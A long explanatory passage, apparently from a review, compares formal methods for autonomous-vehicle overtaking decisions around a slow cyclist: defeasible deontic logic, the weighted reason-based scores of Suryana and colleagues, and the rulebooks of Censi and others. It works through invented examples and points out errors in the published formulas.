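To test the system, Bhuiyan and colleagues designed eight traffic scenarios in a driving simulator and five overtakes for each. In each set of five, two were clearly legal or clearly illegal and three were borderline. If the system calculated a safe distance of 10 metres, for example, a borderline overtake might leave 9 or 11 metres and a clear one might leave 1 or 20.

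Eight driving instructors and 24 other licensed drivers watched videos of the overtakes and judged whether each was legal. Each instructor judged twenty overtakes and each of the other drivers judged ten, for a total of 400 judgements.

| Overtakes | Judgements | Disagreements with the system | Average agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 160 | 27 | 84.85% |
| Borderline | 240 | 95 | 59.38% |

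The counts give slightly different rates, about 83% and 60%. Participants also wrote down why they judged an overtake illegal, and their reasons matched the system's in about 86% of clear cases and 59% of borderline ones.

These figures measure agreement with drivers, not legal accuracy, because the study had no lawyers or courts to supply correct answers. Some participants, including instructors, called an overtake illegal because the car passed on the left, which Queensland allows. The system may have been right in many of the disagreements, but the agreement rate can't show how many.

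Bhuiyan and colleagues take agreement near 50% as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline. This is a reasonable check on the videos, but it gives little support to the system, since coin tosses would produce about the same rate. The system's own threshold determined which cases counted as borderline, and a viewer can hardly tell 9 metres from 11 on a screen. The clear cases are better evidence that the encoding matches ordinary drivers' understanding. But the published results for these cases don't separate the overtakes that depended on an exception from the rest, so they don't show how much the logic's handling of exceptions contributed.

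A later paper, *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* by Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023), presents the method as a way to make driving decisions as well as check them. It appears to report the same experiment, not a replication. Bhuiyan and colleagues say that the method doesn't yet run in real time and that they have only used it in simulation.

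Other researchers have chosen logics that represent time. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Rizaldi encoded the overtaking sections of German traffic law in linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events, and verified the implementation with proof software. Chan, Li and colleagues combine time with duties and exceptions in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*. In their logic, an obligation can distinguish the person in charge of an event from whoever carries it out. That would suit a driverless car, where the software crosses a lane marking but a person or company is responsible for it.

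### Exceptions, risk and the source of the ranking

These logics are good at keeping exceptions visible. A legislator who wanted to raise the British speed limit for the exception would change one condition, and anyone could read the result. They also give useful explanations. In the 2023 paper, the system forbids one overtake because it has no fact establishing a clear view of approaching traffic, and permits it once that fact is added. An engineer then knows whether to look for a fault in the camera, the query or the rule.

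These logics represent risk poorly, because every condition is either true or false. If the law requires 1.5 metres beside a cyclist, a gap of 1.49 metres fails just as a gap of 20 centimetres does. If a medium gap and a large gap both count as safe, both are permitted and neither ranks higher. A designer can add more thresholds, but each creates another sudden change from forbidden to permitted.

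The priorities also need a source, and Horty lists several, including a default's specificity, reliability and authority. Specificity is enough for rule 140, whose wording makes the exception override the ban, but it doesn't settle whether *Pass* should outrank *Line*, because neither is an exception to the other.

The designer could use the expert interviews to rank the defaults, but only after rewriting *Pass*. Taken in pairs, the experts' answers put the cyclist above the policymaker and the policymaker above the passenger. A default to overtake for the cyclist's comfort might therefore rank above *Line*, while one to overtake for the passenger's meeting would rank below it. The reason "The cyclist is slow and the lane is clear" can't have a single place in that ranking because it doesn't specify whose interest the pass serves.

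Horty's system also allows defaults about priorities. One such default might rank *Pass* above *Line* if the passenger is bleeding badly. If another ranked *Line* above *Pass* because the road has a hidden bend, the designer would need a third default to rank the first two.

Weaker reasons also do not combine to outweigh a stronger one. Suppose that a queue of cars, a nervous cyclist and extra emissions each support overtaking, and that each ranks below *Line*. Horty's definition of defeat compares defaults one pair at a time, so *Line* defeats all three, and would still do so if the designer added more lower-ranked reasons. The designer can write a stronger default that applies when all three are present, but ten such reasons would form more than a thousand combinations, and each might need its own place in the ranking.

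## Scoring trajectories for policymaker, driver and cyclist

Numerical scores can reflect small differences in risk and let several weak reasons add up, which ranked defaults can't do. In 2025 Suryana and colleagues presented two linked methods that use such scores, and tested both in simulation on the cyclist case. A supervisor checks the vehicle's behaviour as it drives and calls for a new plan when anyone's score gets too low. An evaluator then compares the candidate plans.

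Both methods score the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver. "Driver" here covers whoever is in the vehicle, including the passenger with the meeting.

### From metres and seconds to scores

Each score starts at 1, for full satisfaction, and falls towards 0 once the vehicle passes some limit. With the values that Suryana and colleagues chose, the formulas are as follows, where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x:

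```
policymaker = exp(-0.2 × metres over the centre line)
driver      = exp(-0.2 × (seconds close behind - 10))
clearance   = exp(-0.2 × (8 - metres from the cyclist))
following   = exp(-0.2 × (seconds too close - 5))
cyclist     = clearance × following
```

The driver's clock runs while the car is within 12 metres of the cyclist, and the cyclist's clock runs while it is within 8 metres. If the car drops back beyond those distances, the score returns to 1, but the clock does not reset, so the low score applies immediately if the car closes in again.

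The supervisor calls for a new plan when any person's score falls below 0.7. The formulas show when each score gets that low, treating the two parts of the cyclist's score separately.

| Score | Limit | Reaches 0.7 at |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The centre line | 1.8 metres over the line |
| Driver | 10 seconds within 12 metres | 11.8 seconds |
| Cyclist, clearance | 8 metres | 6.2 metres |
| Cyclist, following | 5 seconds within 8 metres | 6.8 seconds |

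All three people have the same threshold, but it doesn't protect them equally. The car in the running example is 1.8 metres wide, and almost all of it can be in the opposite lane before the policymaker's score triggers a new plan. A large-gap pass that puts the car 90 centimetres over the line still gets a policymaker score of 0.84. But the driver's score triggers a new plan less than two seconds after the driver's patience runs out.

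Suryana and colleagues took the distance and time limits from research on drivers and cyclists, including a field test in which cyclists met an automated vehicle. They had less evidence for the shape of the curves. They chose exponentials because people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, which they take to imply that perceived risk changes quickly beyond a certain point. But that finding concerns probabilities, and is weak evidence of how a cyclist feels as a car gets a metre closer. The change also isn't especially quick at a decay constant of 0.2, since a score takes about 3.5 metres or 3.5 seconds to halve.

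The constant also determines how different people's concerns are weighed against each other. One metre over the line, one metre too close to the cyclist and one second too long behind the bicycle each reduce a score to 0.82. They are equal because the formulas measure distance in metres and time in seconds, not for any ethical or psychological reason. If the formulas measured distance in feet, a car one metre over the line would score 0.52. Suryana and colleagues say that designers can adjust the constants, but a designer who keeps 0.2 for everything is still choosing how much a metre over the line matters compared with a second of waiting.

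#### A reversed sign

The clearance formula above follows the paper on the evaluator. The paper on the supervisor prints it with the opposite sign, as 1 divided by exp(0.2 × (distance − 8)), which would make the cyclist appear safer as the car gets closer. That version also gives scores of 1.49 at 6 metres and 3.32 at 2 metres, although Suryana and colleagues define every score as lying between 0 and 1.

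The mistake matters because the cyclist's score is the following score multiplied by the clearance score. If the car has spent eight seconds at 6 metres, the following score is 0.55. The wrong sign gives a clearance score of 1.49 and a product of 0.82, so the supervisor does nothing. Correcting the sign lowers the clearance score to 0.67 and the product to 0.37, far below the threshold.

The sign in the published formula may be only a misprint. In the simulation, scores dropped while the car was passing close to the cyclist, as they would under the corrected formula, although the following time could also have caused some of the drop. Suryana and colleagues use the corrected sign for the evaluator, but Suryana's 2026 dissertation has the original sign in the chapter on the supervisor and the corrected one in the chapter on the evaluator. Anyone who programs the supervisor from the published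 formula should reverse the sign first.

### What happens after the trigger

The supervisor works alongside an ordinary planning system with two layers. A global planner joins short, precomputed movements into a path to the destination. It uses the A* search algorithm to find the path that minimises a weighted sum of length, lack of smoothness, closeness to obstacles and use of areas that traffic rules prohibit. A controller then works out the acceleration and steering that will keep the car on the path, looking a short way ahead and recalculating at each time step.

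The supervisor also calculates the three people's scores at each time step. If the lowest score is below its threshold, the planner searches for a new path. Normally, a very high penalty keeps the planner out of prohibited areas, so it doesn't cross the double line. When a low score triggers a new search, the planner can temporarily reduce that penalty and consider paths across the line.

This reduction determines which reason gives way. A low score shows only that the current plan serves somebody badly, not whose reason should yield to improve it. Suryana and colleagues reduced the planner's penalty for crossing the line, so the policymaker's reason gives way. If they had instead reduced the penalty for driving close to obstacles, the same impatient driver might have got a small-gap pass, and the cyclist's reason would have given way. How this vehicle ranks reasons therefore depends on the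 planner's cost weights as well as the supervisor's thresholds.

A smooth ride, the operational reason in the cyclist case, has no score. It counts only in the cost functions of the planner and the controller, so discomfort alone cannot trigger a new plan.

### Thirty-five seconds or eighteen

Suryana and colleagues simulated a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road, once with the ordinary planning system alone and once with the supervisor added.

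Without the supervisor, the car never overtook and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. It repeatedly caught up with the cyclist, braked to avoid a collision, fell back and accelerated again. The policymaker's score stayed at 1. The driver's score began to fall at about ten seconds and was nearly zero by the end, while the cyclist's rose and fell with the car's distance and declined overall.

With the supervisor, the car behaved the same way for the first 11 seconds. At 11.5 seconds, the driver's score triggered a new plan. (The printed formula gives 11.8 seconds at the earliest, so the simulation probably differed slightly from it.) The car crossed into the opposite lane, passed the cyclist, returned and reached its goal after 18 seconds. The scores fell during the pass and then all went back to 1.

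The supervisor saved the driver 17 seconds and spared the cyclist a car that kept surging up behind. It is less clear whether the experts from the interview study would have approved. Their principle allows a vehicle to depart from the law only for the public good, and here the driver's lost time triggered the crossing. The cyclist's discomfort could have triggered it instead. If the car had followed steadily at 7 metres, the cyclist's score would have dropped below 0.7 after less than six seconds, about half the time the driver's score takes. The manoeuvre might have been identical, but its justification would have been different, and an inspector could use a log of the triggers to find out for whose sake the car crossed the line.

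The two runs show that the trigger works with an existing planner, but not that the car picked the right moment. The driver's clock measures impatience, so it can run out just before a bend. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds don't capture how a human driver decides whether it is safe to pass with traffic approaching or on a hilly road with a limited view.

### When no plan meets every threshold

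Suryana and colleagues first write the thresholds as constraints that require every person's score to be at least 0.7 at every moment of the trip. Hardly any plan could satisfy these constraints on the 7-metre-wide road they use for the evaluator.

Every overtake takes the cyclist's score below its threshold, including the large-gap pass that the cyclist would probably welcome. A cyclist 60 centimetres wide who rides half a metre from the edge leaves 5.9 metres of road. Even if the 1.8-metre-wide car drives along the far edge, it passes only 4.1 metres from the cyclist, and the clearance score requires 6.2 metres. If the car stays close behind instead, the driver's score fails after 11.8 seconds.

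The car can keep all three scores at 1 for as long as it follows the cyclist from 13 metres back. It stays in its lane and more than 8 metres from the bicycle, and time counts against the driver's score only when the car is within 12 metres. At 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit, a trip with 20 minutes left would take two hours, and the driver's score would still be 1 throughout.

An engineer could close this gap by scoring the delay to the trip, wherever the car is. But the driver's score would then fall during any long wait and no plan would meet all three thresholds, so a planner that treated them as strict constraints would have no solution. The simulated system avoids this by treating a score below its threshold as a trigger for a new plan. However, the cyclist's score drops below 0.7 when the car draws alongside, which triggers a new plan in the middle of the overtake, when a change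 of plan could be dangerous. Calvert and Mecacci's simulated car avoided that danger because it never reconsidered a pass once it had begun, though being unable to abandon a pass creates other problems.

The system needs another rule. It could choose the plan whose lowest score is highest, which favours whoever would fare worst. It could lower the thresholds in a fixed order, perhaps the driver's first and the cyclist's last, which in effect ranks the parties' reasons. Or it could keep the current plan, which in the cyclist case favours the traffic rule. Suryana and colleagues say that the trigger does not resolve conflicts of values, and that how the planner should select among alternatives is "beyond the scope" of their research.

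The level of the threshold also matters, because the car reacts only after serving somebody badly for a while if it is low, and replans so often that it needs more computing if it is high. Suryana and colleagues suggest learning the levels from data on people. Such data would help establish when cyclists become uncomfortable, but it can't show how much discomfort a cyclist should have to accept so that somebody else arrives on time.

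### One score for a whole trajectory

The evaluator takes over after the supervisor has triggered a new plan and the planner has produced several candidates. Suryana and colleagues give each trajectory T a single score:

S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ × Σ_b α_ib × F_ib(T)

The symbols mean the following:

- *i* stands for a person, here the policymaker, the driver or the cyclist, and *b* for one of that person's reasons.
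- F_ib(T) is the average score of reason *b* over the trajectory. The evaluator scores the reason at each time step, from the planned movements of the car and everyone around it, adds the scores up and divides by the number of steps.
- α_ib is the weight that a person gives to one of their own reasons. Each person's αs add up to 1.
- wᵢ is the weight of the person, and these weights also add up to 1.
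- B(w) is a balance factor between 0 and 1, which is lower when the people's weights are more unequal.

This extends Calvert and Mecacci's earlier sum over reasons, in which every reason counted equally. In the simulation each person has only one reason, so every α is 1 and the inner sum has one term.

The simulated cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The candidate trajectories are the four options described at the start. When the policymaker, driver and cyclist were weighted equally, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

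The method weighted the cyclist equally with the policymaker and the driver, yet it recommended the overtake that brings the car closest to the bicycle. This is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which most of the experts put the cyclist first. The simulation doesn't directly contradict the experts, because it didn't use their weights.

### Why the small gap wins

The time average probably explains much of this. In an invented example, a trajectory lasts ten seconds, the cyclist wants at least 1.5 metres of clearance, and the car spends one second passing at 0.8 metres. The car is 0.7 metres inside the limit, so with the actual decay constant of 0.2, the cyclist's score for that second is exp(−0.2 × 0.7), or 0.87. The score is 1 in each of the other nine seconds, so the average is 0.987.

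The cyclist's average score is high, at 0.987, because nine of the ten seconds were ordinary, even though the other was frightening. If the car had touched the bicycle during that second, the average would still be 0.97. The planner and the controller are supposed to prevent contact, so the evaluator isn't the cyclist's only protection, but its scores are almost the same for a comfortable pass and a terrifying one.

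Waiting lowers the average much more than the cyclist's bad second does because it lasts longer. If the driver's score has just reached 0.7 and the car follows closely for another ten seconds, the driver's average over those seconds is about 0.30. That is a reduction of 0.70, more than fifty times the 0.013 from the cyclist's bad second, which explains why staying behind came last.

Averaging also helps to explain why a small gap can beat a large one. A car is close to the bicycle for only a moment, but it spends longer on the wrong side of the road, because it has to pull out and pull back in. Suppose it is over the line for four of the ten seconds in every overtake. With the cyclist and car in their usual positions, the invented figures give these averages:

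| Gap | Distance over the line | Cyclist | Policymaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.8 m | 0.2 m | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Medium, 1.15 m | 0.55 m | 0.993 | 0.958 |
| Large, 1.5 m | 0.9 m | 1.000 | 0.934 |

Moving from the small gap to the large one raises the cyclist's score by 0.013 and lowers the policymaker's by 0.050. The driver arrives at nearly the same time either way. The small gap scores higher overall at equal weights, and still does until the cyclist's weight is almost four times the policymaker's.

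With the supervisor's limit of 8 metres, the extra room would also raise the cyclist's score only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.27 at the closest point. Both passes are so far inside that limit that the score has almost levelled out.

An engineer could score each trajectory by its worst moment instead of its average. In the same example, the small-gap pass would then score 0.87 for the cyclist and 0.96 for the policymaker, and the large-gap pass would score 1.00 and 0.84. At equal weights, the large gap would now score higher, but only slightly. Suryana notes in his dissertation that designers could combine scores over time in ways other than the uniform average. Using the worst moment also has a weakness, because a car that tailgates for one second gets the same score as one that tailgates for a minute. But the choice of how to combine scores can determine how close the car comes to the cyclist,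 even though it looks much less like an ethical decision than the choice of weights does.

The supervisor works moment by moment, so its results can conflict with the evaluator's. The evaluator may give its highest score to a pass that the supervisor interrupts as soon as the car draws level with the bicycle.

#### The missing compromise

Suryana and colleagues also varied the weights to see when the preferred trajectory changed. The small gap was preferred when the driver had more weight, the large gap when the cyclist did, and staying behind when the policymaker did. The remaining combinations of weights produced ties. They describe the medium gap as balancing driver and cyclist, but they report no weights for which it is the only preferred trajectory.

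The shape of the formulas may be responsible. On an exponential curve, the first few centimetres of a breach lower the score the most, and each further centimetre lowers it a little less. A medium gap incurs the steep initial drop twice, once in the policymaker's score for crossing the line and once in the cyclist's for coming too close. In the table above, if the cyclist's weight is 3.84 times the policymaker's, the small and large gaps tie and the medium gap scores slightly below both. No choice of weights gives the medium gap the highest score. A designer who wants the car to choose compromises would need curves that fall slowly at first and then more steeply.

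Because there is no middle option, a slight change in the weights can also switch the car's behaviour from one extreme to the other. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the study, makes this sensitivity its main conclusion. Two manufacturers with almost the same priorities could therefore sell cars that treat the same cyclist very differently.

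### The balance factor cannot change the winner

On the tracking condition, a vehicle that ignores one of the relevant people completely is not under meaningful human control. Suryana and colleagues include the balance factor B to discourage that. It multiplies two terms:

B(w) = (1 − √((1/n) Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ\*)²) / √(Σ(wᵢ\*)²)) × min(wᵢ / wᵢ\*)

Here n is the number of people and wᵢ\* is each person's ideal weight, normally 1/n. The part in the large brackets measures how far the weights are from the ideal overall. The last part is the smallest share of their ideal weight that any person gets. B is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero.

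The balance factor B depends only on the weights. Once a designer has fixed those, B is the same positive number for all four trajectories, so multiplying their scores by it can't change their order. If the small-gap overtake wins without B, it also wins with it. Suryana and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants strict compliance with the law may sometimes have to change the balance function as well as the weights, but changing the function would scale all four scores equally, and the same trajectory would still win.

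At a weight of zero, every trajectory scores zero. Suryana and colleagues report that no clear preference emerges here, but the scores are equal because of the multiplication, not because the options are equally good. Suppose a designer accepts Raz's account of the double line, so that it excludes the passenger's convenience, and gives the driver a weight of zero. The weighted sum still differs between a large gap and a small one, but multiplying by B erases the difference. The method therefore can't exclude a person's reason and still give the car a basis for choosing.

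There is also a numerical discrepancy. For weights of 0.2 for the policymaker, 0.6 for the driver and 0.2 for the cyclist, Suryana and colleagues give B as 0.487. The printed formula gives something else:

1. The weights differ from one third by −0.133, 0.267 and −0.133, and the root of their mean square is 0.189.
2. Dividing by √(1/3), which is 0.577, gives 0.327.
3. One minus 0.327 is 0.673.
4. The smallest share is 0.2 divided by one third, or 0.6, and 0.673 × 0.6 is 0.404.

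Leaving out the division in the second step gives (1 − 0.189) × 0.6, which is 0.487. The program probably didn't include that division, or the example came from an earlier version of the formula. Suryana's dissertation repeats both the formula and the 0.487. The error changes the total scores but not the choice of trajectory, since B can't affect that choice.

B could still be useful for comparing sets of weights. A regulator might refuse any vehicle whose weights give a B below some minimum, as a check that the manufacturer hasn't ignored anyone. The ideal weights would still need some thought. If the ideal is one third each, a manufacturer that gives the cyclist 0.6 gets the same B as one that gives the driver 0.6, although nearly all the experts would see a large moral difference between them.

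A positive weight includes a person's reason in the sum, but the trajectory with the highest total can still be bad for that person every time. To protect people from a bad trajectory, the factor would have to depend on how the trajectory treats them. For example, it could reduce the total when one person's score is far below the others'.

### Choosing the weights

The main gap in the method, which Suryana and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't say which weights are right or whether they should change with the situation. They start with equal weights for simplicity, but say that real situations often call for unequal ones, such as more weight for safety or for the law. They also don't endorse crossing the line merely because an overtake scored highest. In their view, the scores show the tension between the people, and somebody else has to decide what to do about it.

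They also have doubts about the scores. The policymaker's score falls gradually as the car moves further over the line, but a police officer may see a crossing as either an offence or not, with no degrees. If the policymaker's score were 0 whenever the car was over the line, all three overtakes in the table would get the same 0.6 from the policymaker. The cyclist's score would then decide between them, and the large gap would win if the cyclist had any weight above zero. The gradual score makes the small gap attractive because it rewards the car for crossing the line only slightly.

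The simulation also has only one car and one cyclist, and leaves out the dense traffic and longer negotiations that planners normally handle. Nobody has yet checked whether people who watch such a car feel that it responds to their reasons.

The best argument for the method is that it makes disagreements specific. Suryana and colleagues point out that a designer can work forwards, from weights to a trajectory, or backwards, from a trajectory to the weights that could have produced it. They suggest that authorities could work backwards during type approval, the official check before a new model goes on sale, without seeing the manufacturer's source code. Using the figures in the table, an inspector who saw the car choose the small gap over the large one could infer that it gave the cyclist less than 3.84 times the policymaker's weight. This gives only a range, and it holds only if the inspector's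 formulas match how the car makes decisions, but it is more informative than a manufacturer's assurance that safety comes first.

The rankings from the expert interviews are not enough to set the weights, because they give only an order and a weighted sum needs numerical values. Suppose a designer puts the cyclist first, the policymaker second and the driver third. Weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 fit that order, and so do weights of 0.7, 0.16 and 0.14. Of the three overtakes in the table, the first set selects the one with the small gap and the second selects the one with the large gap.

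## Rulebooks: ranking rules without weights

A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them, so it needs only an order of importance, which isn't enough to set weights. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed the method at nuTonomy, a maker of self-driving cars, and say in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* that its cars used it. Like a weighted score, a rulebook compares whole trajectories, but it applies strict priority wherever one rule ranks above another.

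### How the comparison works

A rule here gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is 0 if the outcome complies fully and rises as the violation gets worse. The rule may come from the law, but it may also concern comfort or the length of the trip.

The choice of measure matters most when the car has to break the rule. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If every breach scores 1, a car that has already exceeded the limit can't improve its score by slowing down. If the score is the time spent above the limit, returning to it quickly improves the score. Multiplying that time by the highest excess speed also penalises going far over. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes. The threshold method could leave the vehicle with no acceptable plan,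 but a rulebook excludes no plans, so the car can still choose one of the least bad outcomes when all are bad.

The priorities form a preorder, in which one rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or the designer can leave their order open. If avoiding collisions ranks above lane keeping, and lane keeping ranks above comfort, then avoiding collisions also ranks above comfort.

Censi and colleagues then define when one outcome, x, is at least as good as another, y:

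```
for every rule r that x violates more than y does,
there is a rule ranked above r that x violates less than y does
```

Outcome x can be at least as good as outcome y despite doing worse on comfort if it does better on lane keeping, but better comfort can't make up for worse lane keeping. If x is at least as good as y and y isn't at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. Censi and colleagues prove that these comparisons can't form a cycle, with x better than y, y better than z and z better than x. They also prove that two outcomes tie only if they violate every rule to the same degree.

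If the designer ranks every rule above or below every other, the comparison follows strict priority. The highest-ranked rule on which two outcomes differ determines which is better, much as the first differing letter determines the order of two words in a dictionary.

A smaller violation of one rule can't make up for a larger violation of another rule of equal rank, because neither rule is above the other. If these are the only two rules, one manoeuvre is at least as good as another only if it violates neither rule more. To allow trade-offs, the designer has to merge the rules into one, for example by adding their violation scores with positive weights. A weighted score is therefore a rulebook in which all the rules have equal rank and have been merged into one.

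Two unranked rules produce the same comparisons as two equally ranked rules that the designer has not merged. The designer can later rank either unranked rule above the other, but can merge equally ranked rules and not reorder them.

### The cyclist case under six orders

Suppose the car behind the cyclist has three rules. Clearance measures how far the gap falls short of what the cyclist needs, line measures how far the car crosses the double line, and delay measures the time lost. These violations are invented:

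| Option | Clearance | Line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | 0 s |
| Medium gap | 0.3 m | 1.0 m | 0 s |
| Large gap | 0 m | 1.5 m | 0 s |
| Stay behind | 0 m | 0 m | 60 s |

If clearance comes first, the small and medium gaps lose at once, because the other two options have no shortfall. The large gap and staying behind tie on clearance, so the next rule decides. If that rule is the line, staying behind wins by 0 to 1.5 metres. If it is delay, the large gap wins by 0 to 60 seconds. There are six possible strict orders:

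| Priority, highest first | Best option |
|---|---|
| Clearance, line, delay | Stay behind |
| Clearance, delay, line | Large gap |
| Line, clearance, delay | Stay behind |
| Line, delay, clearance | Stay behind |
| Delay, clearance, line | Large gap |
| Delay, line, clearance | Small gap |

If the designer ranks clearance first and leaves line and delay unranked against each other, two options remain, the large gap and staying behind. The large gap violates the line rule more, staying behind violates the delay rule more, and neither does better than the other on any higher rule. Neither option therefore ranks above the other, and they are not ranked as equal either, but both rank above the small and medium gaps.

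A rulebook can use the experts' rankings without inventing any weights. If clearance is treated as the cyclist's concern, the line as the policymaker's and delay as the passenger's, the car would pass with a large gap under the rankings of the seven experts who put the policymaker last. It would stay behind the cyclist under the rankings of the other ten who gave one. This translation is rough because the experts ranked people, not these measures.

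The units don't matter under strict priority either, because the car only compares one shortfall in clearance with another. In the Delft method, by contrast, measuring the gap in feet changed the scores.

The medium gap never wins under a strict order, because another option always does better on the deciding rule. It can win if the designer puts delay first and merges the other two rules into a weighted sum. With these figures, it has the lowest total if clearance counts between 1.25 and 1.67 times as much as the line, but that range depends on the invented violations. On the road described at the start, every extra ten centimetres of clearance for the cyclist puts the vehicle ten centimetres further over the line, so the middle option would never be the only one with the lowest total in a plain weighted sum.

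Censi and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a stationary vehicle instead of a cyclist, using the planner for their Renault Zoe test car. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room, but when the order was reversed, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close. A rule against being blocked ranked above both, so waiting behind the obstacle was never the best plan. A designer who kept that rule for cyclists would have to decide whether a bicycle at 5 km/h blocks the road, and German law leaves much the same question open about continuing a trip.

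### Rules that should yield only sometimes

A fixed order works badly for the double line. If clearance ranks first, then the line, then delay, the car stays behind whether the delay is a minute or an hour. If delay ranks above the line, the car crosses even to save one second. No fixed order of these three rules can express Suryana and colleagues' principle, which allows the car to cross for the public good but not for the passenger's convenience.

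Prioritised defaults can include defaults that change the ranking when the facts change. A rulebook has only one ranking, so the designer has to write the context into the rules. For Britain, the line rule could score 0 whenever the exception for slow cyclists applies. The large gap would then violate none of the three rules and rank first under any order. If the cyclist sped up to 17 km/h, the exception would lapse and the violation would go back to 1.5 metres. A separate rule against collisions, ranked at the top, would still keep the car away from an oncoming lorry.

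The public-good condition needs a different change. The designer could split delay into two rules, ranking delay to the people queuing behind above the rule against crossing the line, and delay to the passenger below it. The car would then make the large-gap pass if six cars were waiting, but stay in its lane if nobody was behind, however late the passenger was. A one-second delay to a single driver would also justify crossing, so the rule for people behind would have to count only delays beyond some limit.

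Changes like these can upset comparisons that already worked. Censi and colleagues wanted a basic rulebook that each country could adapt, so they proved that three kinds of change never reverse an existing strict preference: ranking a pair that was unranked, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a rule below all the others. Rewriting the line rule for Britain and inserting a new delay rule above it are not among the three. A manufacturer that made either change would need to recheck how its cars behave wherever the line rule matters.

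### Relaxing the lowest rules first

A rulebook compares trajectories that a planner has already proposed. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, also use the rules' priorities to compute steering and acceleration. They sort the rules into classes and rank every class, so any two rules either have equal priority or one outranks the other.

They also compare trajectories more simply, by the highest class of rule that each one violates. In their example, avoiding collisions is the top class, lane keeping and the speed limit share the middle one, and comfort is at the bottom. One of three trajectories ends in a collision, so it comes last. The other two violate rules in the middle class, and the one with the smaller worst violation ranks higher, at 0.35 against 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. That scale includes a hidden choice of weights,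 because somebody has to decide how many kilometres per hour over the limit are as bad as half a metre outside the lane.

The controller then searches for a trajectory as follows:

1. It treats every rule as a fixed constraint and tries to follow the middle of the lane.
2. If no trajectory meets all the constraints, it relaxes the lowest class and tries again.
3. If that fails, it restores the lowest class and relaxes the next one up, then relaxes both together, and continues upwards through the combinations.
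4. It stops at the first combination that works and reports which rules it had to relax.

Three classes give eight combinations of classes to relax, including the one that relaxes nothing. In the cyclist case, no option satisfies all three rules. If the delay rule ranks lowest, relaxing it lets the car stay behind the cyclist, and if the line rule ranks lowest, relaxing it produces the large-gap pass. Both results match the table of orders.

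The controller adds a penalty for the squared violation of each relaxed rule, and Xiao and colleagues choose larger penalties for higher classes. If the controller has to relax two classes at once, a large enough breach of the lower class could outweigh a small breach of the higher one. The priority is therefore strict between rules that the controller keeps and rules that it relaxes, but not among the relaxed ones.

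The shape used to model each vehicle also matters when centimetres decide whether a pass is allowed. The distance between two rectangles is awkward to calculate and doesn't change smoothly, so Xiao and colleagues cover each vehicle with a row of overlapping disks and keep the disks apart. By their formula, three disks covering a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide stick out 27 centimetres on each side. Six disks stick out about 7 centimetres but require more constraints. With too few disks, the controller could reject a pass that leaves the cyclist enough room.

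The case studies apply this controller to a detailed model of a car in several driving scenarios. The car controls its steering acceleration and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and tries to keep both small. An extended version, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), compares offline and online versions of the controller. The offline controller is given all road users' movements for the whole period in advance, and if it has to relax a rule, it starts again from the beginning. The online controller detects only the road users within sensor range, and applies a rule about pedestrians, for example, once it has detected one. Only the online version resembles the situation of a car about to pull out behind a cyclist.

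The offline version is better suited to judging a manoeuvre afterwards. An inspector gives it a recorded trajectory, and the trajectory fails if the controller can find a better one. Xiao and colleagues admit that even a slightly better alternative is enough for a trajectory to fail, which could make the failure rate undesirably high. A car that left the cyclist 1.49 metres could fail because 1.50 was possible. They suggest adding a "provisional pass" that would lead to further investigation.

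### Comparing uncertain outcomes

When a real car pulls out, the cyclist may wobble and a lorry may come round the bend. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends the method to such cases. In this version, published in March, each manoeuvre has a range of possible violations with a probability for each. Every rule gets a risk measure, which turns that range into one number, and a threshold for acceptable risk:

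risk-aware violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

For example, a large-gap pass might leave the cyclist enough room 95% of the time and fall 0.3 metres short in the other 5%, when the cyclist wobbles. The usual risk measures give quite different results:

- The expected violation, or average, is 0.015 metres.
- The worst case is 0.3 metres.
- Value at risk at the 90% level is the smallest figure that the violation stays within at least 90% of the time, which here is 0.
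- Conditional value at risk at the same level is the average over the worst 10% of outcomes, or 0.15 metres.

Without a threshold, staying well back beats the pass on clearance by the worst-case, average or conditional measure. If a risk of up to 0.2 metres is acceptable, the pass meets that threshold on every measure except the worst case. On the conditional measure, the two options then tie on clearance, and the choice depends on the next rule.

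Wongpiromsarn also models how other people respond to the car. In the main example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. A pedestrian might step out by accident, and one who wants to cross might take the car's slowing as an invitation.

| Manoeuvre | Chance of a pedestrian in the road | Impact speed squared if so | Other rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|
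| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | Lane keeping |

Avoiding pedestrians ranks highest, followed by lane keeping. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, with no order between them. On average, slowing gently is worse for pedestrians than keeping going (1.75 against 0.225, where lower is better), because it makes a collision ten times as likely and reduces the impact speed only a little. In the worst case, slowing gently is better (175 against 225).

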